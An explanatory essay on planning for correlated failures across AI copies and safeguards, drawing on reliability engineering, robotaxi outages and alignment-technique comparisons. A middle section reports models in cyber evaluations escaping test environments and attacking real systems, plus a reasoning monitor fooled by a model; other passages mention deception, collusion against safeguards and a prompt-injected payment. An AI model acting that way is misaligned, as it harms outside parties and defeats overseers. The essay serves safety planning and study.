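# Planning for rare AI failures that happen together

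## Why AI failures can be rare and still strike together

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers of nuclear plants, aircraft and rockets have studied them for decades. AI developers have met them more recently, because they train a model once and then run it many times. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, and thousands of machines can each run a copy of the model from the same file at once. These copies answer customers' questions, write software, screen loan applications and steer cars, and all of them sometimes fail.

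Errors can be harder to catch when many copies of an AI make the same one at once. If a hundred copies of a hospital's assistant each give one wrong answer over a year, for unrelated reasons, the staff can catch and correct them one by one. If all hundred misread the same drug label on the same Monday morning, there are no more errors than before, but the pharmacists who would normally catch one now face a hundred, and a doctor who asks another copy for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer.

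### A thousand copies

If each of 1,000 copies of an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures, meaning the long-run average, is 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days.

If the copies fail independently, the average of 0.1 failures a day is a fair picture of what happens. About nine days in ten pass without a failure, and most of the others have exactly one. The chance of 100 failures on the same day is below one in 10^260. If a single flaw shared by every copy causes all the failures, each copy still fails on one day in 10,000 and the average is still 0.1. But all 1,000 copies now fail on the same day, and none fail on the other 9,999.

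| | Independent copies | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | about 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures on a given day | practically zero | 0.01% |
| Chance of 1,000 days with no failure at all | practically zero | about 90% |

After 1,000 days, the operator of the independent fleet has seen around a hundred failures and knows a good deal about them. The operator of the other fleet has most probably seen none, so that fleet appears safer, even though all its copies can fail on the same day. Both fleets have the same average failure rate, so the average doesn't reveal this risk, and someone who relies on the logs will prefer the fleet that has it.

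That fleet is more dangerous if a thousand failures in one day do more damage than a thousand spread over 27 years. They usually do, because repair crews, call centres and financial reserves are sized for an ordinary day. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that produces a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware.

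Harm can also concentrate on individuals. A person turned down by one bank can normally try another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that when several banks score applicants with the same model, a single error can shut an applicant out of all of them. The paper therefore looks at the joint failure probability (the chance that all the models fail the same person) rather than the usual measure, each model's average error.

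Real fleets fall between the two extremes. Engineers describe the mix with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and also make its redundant partners fail.

### The flaw and the event that sets it off

A common cause is one event or shared component that makes several units or safeguards fail at once. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, describes such failures in digital control systems as a systematic fault combined with a specific event that triggers it. The fault may be in every copy from the first day but have no effect until that event occurs. If the trigger is rare, such as an unusual input, a date or a lost connection, the failure is rare too. When the trigger does occur, many copies can fail together because they all have the fault.

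The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) gives the example of emergency diesel generators. A power plant has more than one, so that another can run if the first will not. Bad fuel oil keeps both from starting. A plugged radiator may keep one from starting and make the other cut out later, so the maintenance log shows two different faults with the same cause. Anyone who sorts incidents by symptom will miss the connection. The 1995 technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures* reports that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that rely on redundancy.

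### Many copies at once

When failures are correlated across copies, many units fail at the same moment. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, in central China. Police described a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Gioino (2026), in Fortune, reported waits of up to two hours. Singh (2026), in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds, so the fault stopped a tenth of the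 fleet or perhaps much more.

A Chinese report from July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), traces the halt to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, after which each car followed its minimal-risk rule and stopped where it was. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

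If the account is right, every car did what its designers intended. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm if the safeguards fail. One stationary car is a small hazard because other drivers can steer round it, but a hundred on a city's main roads are a much larger one. Here, a rule meant to keep each car safe produced that larger hazard. The support desk had a similar problem, because help within five minutes is a reasonable promise when one car breaks down but not when a hundred stop together. In one car, a message on the screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, and the passenger who pressed the SOS button was told that help was on its way, but nobody came.

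### Several safeguards at once

Correlation across safeguards means that the safeguards around a system fail together, so even a single copy's error can cause an accident. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter on what users may ask, a monitor that checks a model's actions, or a person who approves each payment. Because any safeguard can fail, developers use several, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This approach is called defence in depth. Safety specialists often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up.

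Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten weaker safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, ten times the risk with the single better safeguard. Even a slight correlation can greatly increase the risk. If a condition that defeats all ten safeguards arises one time in 1,000, the chance that they all fail is about one in 1,000, ten million times the independent estimate.

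The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows how a backup can add almost no protection. Two units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's attitude and movement, one active and one on standby. About 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the active unit's software tried to convert a number too large for its new format, and the unit shut down. The flight computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the rule that a unit should shut down after such an error to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. A second identical unit protects well against a random fault in the first, but here neither unit had a random fault, and the error was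 in the design they shared.

AI developers run the same risk when their safeguards have a common origin. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques (methods meant to keep a model from causing harm) against seven failure modes (ways a system or safeguard can fail, each with the condition that causes it). Three of the techniques are easy to add to current models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the better-rated ones. In the second, another model does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three rely on the same sequence of training steps and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it, and Dung and Mai conclude that they share almost all their failure modes. A model that behaved well during training and differently afterwards might defeat all three. Dung and Mai call their comparison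 exploratory, and it rests on reasoning, not experiment.

Models that check one another's work can also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a software process in which one model writes the code, another defends it and a third attacks it to find weaknesses. If all three come from one model family, a weakness that the first misses is likely to escape the others too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input and give the same wrong answer, which a reader may mistake for a reliable consensus.

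Both kinds of correlation can occur at once. If all copies of a model have the same training, filter and monitor, a text that gets past all three in one copy works on every copy.

### What copies have in common

The most obvious thing copies share is their weights. Copies with the same weights respond similarly to the same input, so a prompt that defeats one will probably defeat the rest. Models with different weights may still have learned the same errors from shared training data. Operators usually give all copies of a service the same written instructions, so a badly worded sentence affects every copy. The copies also call the same tools, perhaps a search engine or a payment service, and if a tool returns wrong data, they all act on it. An update can introduce a new flaw into every copy at once. Shared hosting can cause otherwise unrelated copies to fail together. In December 2025, for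 example, a power outage in San Francisco stopped many of the robotaxis of Waymo, Baidu's American competitor.

Dependence through suppliers is harder to see, because two firms with different vendors may still rely on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so one fault can affect several sectors at once. Sharing a model also has advantages, since a developer who finds the flaw can fix it once for every copy.

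Buying models from several providers protects against simultaneous failures less than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce, so counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which examines language models as traders in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. If that holds in other fields, the problem will grow as models improve, but the paper leaves open whether it does. Writing versions of a program separately does not guarantee that they fail independently either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment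 in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of one program in three languages, and still found substantial common failure.

### What a good record can teach

Operators learn most of what they know about failure from frequent failures. Those have their own causes, and fixing them may leave a shared flaw in place. The Ariane engineers kept software that had worked well on Ariane 4, although it served no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight, which produced the oversized number. Years of success on Ariane 4 had shown only that the software worked on Ariane 4's trajectory. Baidu claimed over 190 million kilometres without a safety driver, as Singh reported just after the Wuhan halt. One of its cars had earlier fallen into a construction pit in Chongqing. Engineers could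 learn something about handling pits from that accident, but very little about a hundred cars stopping together.

Insurers face the same limit. According to an industry report covered by Asia Insurance Review, loss histories and performance metrics become unreliable for judging systemic AI risk. Spreading policies across regions and industries does not help much when policyholders all use nearly identical systems.

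Near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, are more informative if someone interprets them correctly. Suppose one copy of an AI system obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page and starts a payment, but a clerk happens to notice and stops it. Failure statistics would count this as one error with no loss, but someone who knows that 1,000 copies read the same kind of page would see that all of them may be vulnerable. People need somewhere to report such events. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's safety reporting system. The database would give insurers the data they now lack on the frequency and severity of losses.

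### What a contingency plan adds

Prevention makes a shared failure less likely but cannot make it impossible. Even in nuclear engineering, with its long experience, the IAEA notes that demonstrating the absence of common-cause failures in digital systems is still under discussion. As Dung and Mai point out, nuclear operators therefore have emergency response strategies as well as reliable plants.

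A contingency plan is a response decided in advance. It has a trigger, which is the observation that starts it, a list of actions, a person in charge, and a condition for returning to normal. It usually also needs a fallback, which is a way to do the work or keep people safe while the AI system is stopped or failing. For a robotaxi company, the trigger might be ten cars halted within two minutes. At the tenth call, a named manager would take charge, alert the traffic police, and send drivers to move the cars, even if nobody yet knew the cause. Without a plan, support staff would handle each call separately.

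Preparing such plans has a natural order. Planners first find the failures that share a cause, then measure how strongly they are linked. Next they estimate how probable the failures are, which is difficult for events that have never happened and more difficult still for a dependent hazard, one whose probability or form changes with the AI system, its tests or the response to it. A developer or regulator can use those estimates to decide which failures need a plan, since nobody can prepare for all of them. Only then is it worth writing and equipping the response, which the people who would carry it out must rehearse. If a rehearsal reveals a shared cause that nobody had listed, they may well have to return to the first step.

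## Finding the failures that share a cause

The first task is to list the failures that could affect many copies or several safeguards at once. Most organisations already keep a risk register, but its entries usually describe harms, such as a data leak or a wrong payment, with little about their causes. To find the causes, planners can list the shared parts, analyse how those parts could lead to harm, and read records of past failures.

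An invented service can illustrate the first two steps. A company receives invoices as PDFs, and a document reader, which is ordinary software, turns each one into text. An AI assistant reads the text and drafts a payment. A second AI model from the same provider, the monitor, checks the draft against the same text and a list of open orders. A clerk then reads the assistant's summary and approves or rejects the payment.

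### An inventory of shared parts

The inventory lists every part that more than one copy or safeguard depends on. Whoever compiles it asks, for each part, what else fails if that part fails.

| Shared part | What depends on it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Assistant, monitor, clerk's summary | All of them work from the same wrong text |
| AI provider | Assistant, monitor | Both stop, or both change after an update |
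| Written instructions | Every copy of the assistant | Every copy applies the same bad rule |
| List of open orders | Assistant, monitor | A false order makes a false invoice look right |

The document reader is easy to overlook because it is neither an AI model nor a safeguard. Suppose it misreads one digit of a bank account number. The assistant copies the wrong number into the draft. The monitor finds that the draft matches the extracted text, and the clerk sees the wrong number in a tidy summary, so neither of the company's two safeguards can catch the error.

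Assumptions also belong in the inventory, though asset registers don't list them. The monitor's and the clerk's checks both depend on each PDF having come from the supplier named on it, so a convincing fake could get past both. Suppliers' own suppliers belong in the inventory as well. The search could go on forever, so a sensible place to stop is a part that the organisation can neither change nor prepare to do without.

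### Three ways to look for hazards

An inventory shows what the safeguards share, but not how harm would happen. Engineers have methods for working that out, and three common ones reveal different problems in the invoice service.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, an analyst goes through a system's parts one at a time and records how each can fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For the document reader, an entry might list a misread digit, a payment to a stranger, and detection by the monitor. This is useful because it makes the company think about the reader. But the analyst has assumed that the monitor will catch the error without asking where the monitor gets its text. Each line of an FMEA normally assumes that everything else works, so the method is weak on failures that happen together.

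Fault tree analysis works backwards from the accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Here the top of the tree is "money goes to the wrong account", which happens only if the assistant drafts a wrong payment, the monitor passes it and the clerk approves it. An "AND gate" joins these three events. The analyst then asks what could cause each of them and finds "reader misreads the account number" under all three branches. That one event is therefore enough to cause the accident, even though the AND gate seems to require three separate failures.

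A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just sufficient to cause the accident. If an AND gate seems to require three failures but a cut set below it contains only one event, that event is a common cause. Analysts can find it before they assign any probabilities to the tree, but only if they recognise it as the same event wherever it appears. If one analyst writes "scanning error" under the assistant and another writes "bad input" under the monitor, the tree will show two unrelated events.

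System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents caused by inadequate control, whether or not a part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method. The analyst names the losses to avoid and draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information they act on. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last step is to work out what could lead to each unsafe action or omission.

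In the invoice service, the clerk's control action is approval. The diagram shows that the clerk approves payments without seeing any invoices, only summaries written by the assistant whose work the clerk is checking. In a second scenario, the assistant drafts 600 payments in an hour at the end of the month, and a clerk used to 20 approves them in batches to meet the deadline. An FMEA or a fault tree made up of broken parts would probably leave this out, because nothing has broken. If the reported explanation is right, the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in the same way, with every car obeying its rule.

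Analysts using STPA can also miss a shared cause. Its diagram would show the assistant and the monitor as separate boxes, and the method doesn't require the analyst to note that one provider runs both. Requiring every analyst to use the inventory's names for parts helps with both STPA and fault trees, because the same event then has the same label wherever it appears.

### Seven techniques against seven failure modes

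Developers can examine their safeguards in the same way. In Dung and Mai's ten-layer example, the chance that every layer fails ranges from one in ten billion to one in ten. Finding where real safeguards fall in that range requires comparing how they fail, which Dung and Mai's table does for seven alignment techniques.

The first three are the ones developers can easily add to current models: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong training. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that gives explanations and answers questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, and a stronger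 model learns from the combined result.

The seven failure modes are as follows:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in its development, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** models cooperate to defeat a safeguard.
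- **Spread:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment.
- **Judging:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model carries the lessons of its training into new situations in a dangerous way.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

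| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
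| Scientist AI | yes | unclear (text: yes) | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no (text: possible) | no (text: possible) | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share all five of RLHF's weaknesses, so adding them to RLHF removes none of those weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but both are expensive, and a company that fears falling behind its competitors may not pay for them.

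Dung and Mai are cautious about the comparison, with good reason. Their table and text disagree in three places, shown in brackets. They deliberately chose general failure modes, which can affect many techniques, so some of the overlap results from that choice. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may also fail in different cases. Finally, the comparison covers ways of training and designing models but not monitoring and testing, on which developers also rely.

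The format is still useful because a developer can replace the rows with its own filters, monitors and human checks, and the columns with conditions from its hazard analysis. Any column with a "yes" in every row is a candidate for a contingency plan. In the invoice service, "reader misreads the file" would be such a column.

### One contractor and four laboratories

Incident records can reveal shared parts that nobody put in the inventory. For each record, the planner asks which part failed, what triggered the failure, why the safeguards didn't stop it, and who else depends on that part. A series of incidents in 2026 shows how much work this can take.

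Irregular, a company that works for several AI developers, tests how well their unreleased models can hack. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests to measure its full ability, so safety depends heavily on keeping the test environment closed.

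In July, the AI developer Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs of its Claude models for signs that the models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, about one in 23,500, Claude got out of an Irregular exercise and broke into real systems. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same organisation, because the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open.

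Other developers then reported incidents of their own. Some of these share the cause and some do not.

| Whose models | Who provided the test | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
| OpenAI (one incident) | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
| Meta (one incident) | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
| Google (three incidents) | Irregular | Connection open by mistake |
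| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Connection open on purpose |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | OpenAI | Models exploited an unknown software flaw |

The evidence is firmest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which published detailed accounts. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's Irregular case and distinguishes it from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the security news site The Record, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. Semafor reported that the laboratories attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration. In September, Google confirmed its three incidents from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed them to the same security issues.

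The companies disagree about how many failures there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and treats the later disclosures as the same incident, but Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. An expert quoted by The Record objected that incidents with the same root cause can still be separate incidents.

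Anthropic's account fits the details better, and it points to two shared causes. All the Irregular cases involved the open internet connection, but the unlucky company name explains only four of Anthropic's runs, OpenAI's case and at least part of Google's. If Irregular had changed only the name, Claude could still have published its package and scanned its 9,000 targets. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, which deals with the wider cause.

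The belief that the environment was closed also weakened several safeguards at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The instructions to the model could have been a second layer if they had forbidden it to use the internet, but they said that there was no internet, which gave it a reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic concluded that this was only part of the explanation, because the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the malicious package, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The clerk in the invoice service has the same problem,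 since the summary comes from the assistant that the clerk is supposed to check.

Anthropic's first review covered runs in which the company believed Claude could have got online. The AI agent it used to find those runs overlooked a set of transcripts, and the review missed a fourth incident, from January, that came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Planners looking for a shared cause should include some cases that everyone believes are safe.

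The incidents outside Irregular need different remedies. According to OpenAI, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and told them which networks they could attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Clearer instructions might have helped there, but closing an accidental connection would not have. In the Hugging Face case, the models broke through an existing barrier. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, adds an incident involving the model Kimi in a test that another firm, Frontier Security, ran with AISI's software. It also cites a warning from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler that conflating such incidents could lead to the wrong corrective measures.

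Separating the incidents can also hide a link. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published the malicious package in the Irregular test and took unauthorised actions in AISI's. A planner who sorts incidents by contractor instead of by model will see these two as unrelated and miss a possible common cause, Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic has some evidence for this cause. In a simulated test of the same kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Each incident therefore belongs under every shared part that contributed to it.

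Public records make this sorting difficult. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, groups the cases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta under Irregular. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a separate entry that also covers Anthropic's cases, so anyone who counts entries will count them twice. Slow disclosure added to the difficulty. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular told the four laboratories in late July, but they informed the public one by one over seven weeks. Until the last one did, an outsider would have underestimated how many developers shared the fault.

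Public records contain fewer near misses because nobody has to explain a loss. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) published two of its own in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information either time. For the inventory, the key and the connection point matter more than the size of the loss, because the next step is to find out what else depends on them.

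### What regulators require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to a structured search for systemic risks. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, using sources that include serious incidents and near misses, and write scenarios for each risk they identify. The Code mentions that cascading effects can make a risk systemic. However, it does not explicitly require developers to list the parts that their safeguards share, so a developer could follow the Code without making such a list.

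The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical function, the register must also include the important subcontractors. Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier elsewhere. Supervisors collect the registers and can see which suppliers many firms share. In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

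The UK's critical third parties regime puts more of the work on the supplier. The Treasury can designate a company as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its important services. The map can reveal dependencies that customers cannot see, but only after someone has recognised that the supplier is critical.

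Both regimes have gaps in their coverage of AI. If a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a small vendor and doesn't consider it critical, the bank may list the vendor but not the developer of the underlying model. Both regimes also cover only suppliers to financial firms, so neither would have shown that four AI laboratories used the same testing contractor.

### How a list goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to sort risks by topic. A developer might have separate teams for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, and one filter that screens requests for all three. Each team records "filter misses a harmful request" as an unlikely event in its own area. A single filter failure would expose all three areas on the same day, but a manager who reads the register sees three separate unlikely events, each with the other two areas still under control. Topics are convenient because they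 match departments and the headings of official codes, but a shared cause usually affects several topics.

The remedy is to give each entry separate fields for the part that fails, the event that triggers the failure, and the safeguards the failure would defeat. The topic can stay as a fourth field. Sorting the list by part will then group the three entries about the filter.

Lists also go out of date. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to anyone, but its check missed a little-known website. New sites appear all the time, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run. A model update or a change of subcontractor can also make a list wrong, and an intelligent adversary can link safeguards that were unconnected when the planners drew up the list.

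A cause can also be too broad to be useful. "Human error" or "misalignment" would cover almost every incident of 2026, but an engineer couldn't tell from either what to change. "Test environment connected to the internet without the tester's knowledge" is more useful because engineers can check for it before the next run, and it still covers incidents at four laboratories.

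## Measuring how strongly failures are linked

An inventory can show that two safeguards depend on the same part, and a comparison like Dung and Mai's can show that the same conditions threaten both. Neither shows how often the two fail together. To measure that, someone has to run both safeguards on the same inputs and count the cases where both fail.

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 harmful requests to a filter and a monitor. The filter misses 200 (2%) and the monitor misses 500 (5%). If they fail independently, the monitor should miss about 5% of the 200 requests the filter missed, which is 10. If it misses 80 instead, the two share a weakness, and eight times as many harmful requests get past both as the developer would expect from multiplying the two rates. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures, here 8, is a simple measure of the link. A ratio of 1 means the failures are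 independent, and a ratio below 1 means each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses.

Both safeguards have to see every request in such a test. In normal operation, a monitor may see only the requests the filter let through. Its logs then show its miss rate on those requests, but not the overall miss rate needed for comparison.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of this kind concerned ordinary software. Engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. This works as intended only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

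Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

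Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently. Multiplying the 27 success rates gives the chance that no program fails on an input. A similar calculation gives the chance that exactly one fails, and the remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail together. Over a million inputs, that comes to about 126 joint failures. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

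Having the same teachers doesn't explain why students made the same mistakes, because all the common faults that had been analysed involved programs from both universities. For example, one task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student covered only one of the two cases.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, since they had tested only one problem, with programs of up to about 1,000 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

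### Some inputs are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why writing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Of all the people who might write a given program, let θ be the share whose version would fail on a given input. θ is then the probability that a version picked at random fails on that input.

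If two programs come from separate random picks, the chance that both fail on this input is θ × θ, or θ². Averaged over all the inputs the programs will meet, the chance of a joint failure is E[θ²], where E stands for the average. Someone who assumes independence calculates something else, the average failure probability squared, or E[θ]². The difference between the two is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input:

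Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − E[θ]²

and therefore

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if practically all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if no programmer has seen another's work.

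The effect can be large. Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that half of all programs fail on each of the other 1%. The average failure probability is 0.5%, so if failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on one input in 40,000. They actually both fail on 1% × ½ × ½ of inputs, or one in 400.

Knight and Leveson's tables provide real data for the same calculation. Their average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about one input in two million. The average pair failed together on about 13 in a million. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, almost all of those joint failures come from some inputs being harder than others. Language models also share hard inputs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it compared gave wrong answers to the same 160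 questions, out of more than 12,000.

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both, but different inputs may be hard for a filter and a clerk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the formula for two different checkers, which replaces the variance with the covariance of their difficulties. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that using deliberately different methods can therefore, in principle, make joint failures rarer than they would be if the failures were independent.

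Suppose that half of a company's invoices are scans and half are digital files. One checker fails on 2% of the scans and never on the digital files, and the other does the reverse. Each fails on 1% of all invoices. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one invoice in 10,000, but they never fail on the same invoice.

### The beta factor

Nobody knows θ for every input that a live system will meet. Nuclear engineers often use a cruder model that needs only one extra number, the beta factor (β), and counts all failures outside that shared part as independent. If each of n safeguards fails with probability Q, the chance that all fail is approximately

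βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If instead 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, that cause alone makes them fail together 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or one time in a thousand. Independent failures add only 0.009³, which is less than one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the independent estimate.

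| Safeguards, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Once a system has two safeguards of the same kind, adding another barely reduces the risk, whereas halving β halves it. A developer with three linked safeguards would usually reduce the risk more by removing something the safeguards share than by adding a fourth.

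Engineers estimate β from maintenance records. If the records of many plants contain 200 failures of a certain type of pump, and 20 of those had a cause that also disabled the backup pumps, β is 10%. Analysts have to judge which failures shared a cause. An analyst who fails to notice that bad fuel stopped two generators will record two independent failures and get a β that is too low.

The model also assumes that a common cause makes every unit in the group fail, which is often too pessimistic for a large group. Of Knight and Leveson's 1,255 joint failures, 551 involved just two of the 27 programs. For large groups, engineers use extended versions of the model, with separate numbers for two, three or more units failing together.

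AI developers have no comparable records. Nuclear plants run similar pumps for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may have different flaws. Developers also seldom publish how often their safeguards fail, let alone which ones failed together. A test can estimate β for one pair of safeguards on one set of inputs, but applying that value to another pair is a guess. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* also argues that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires.

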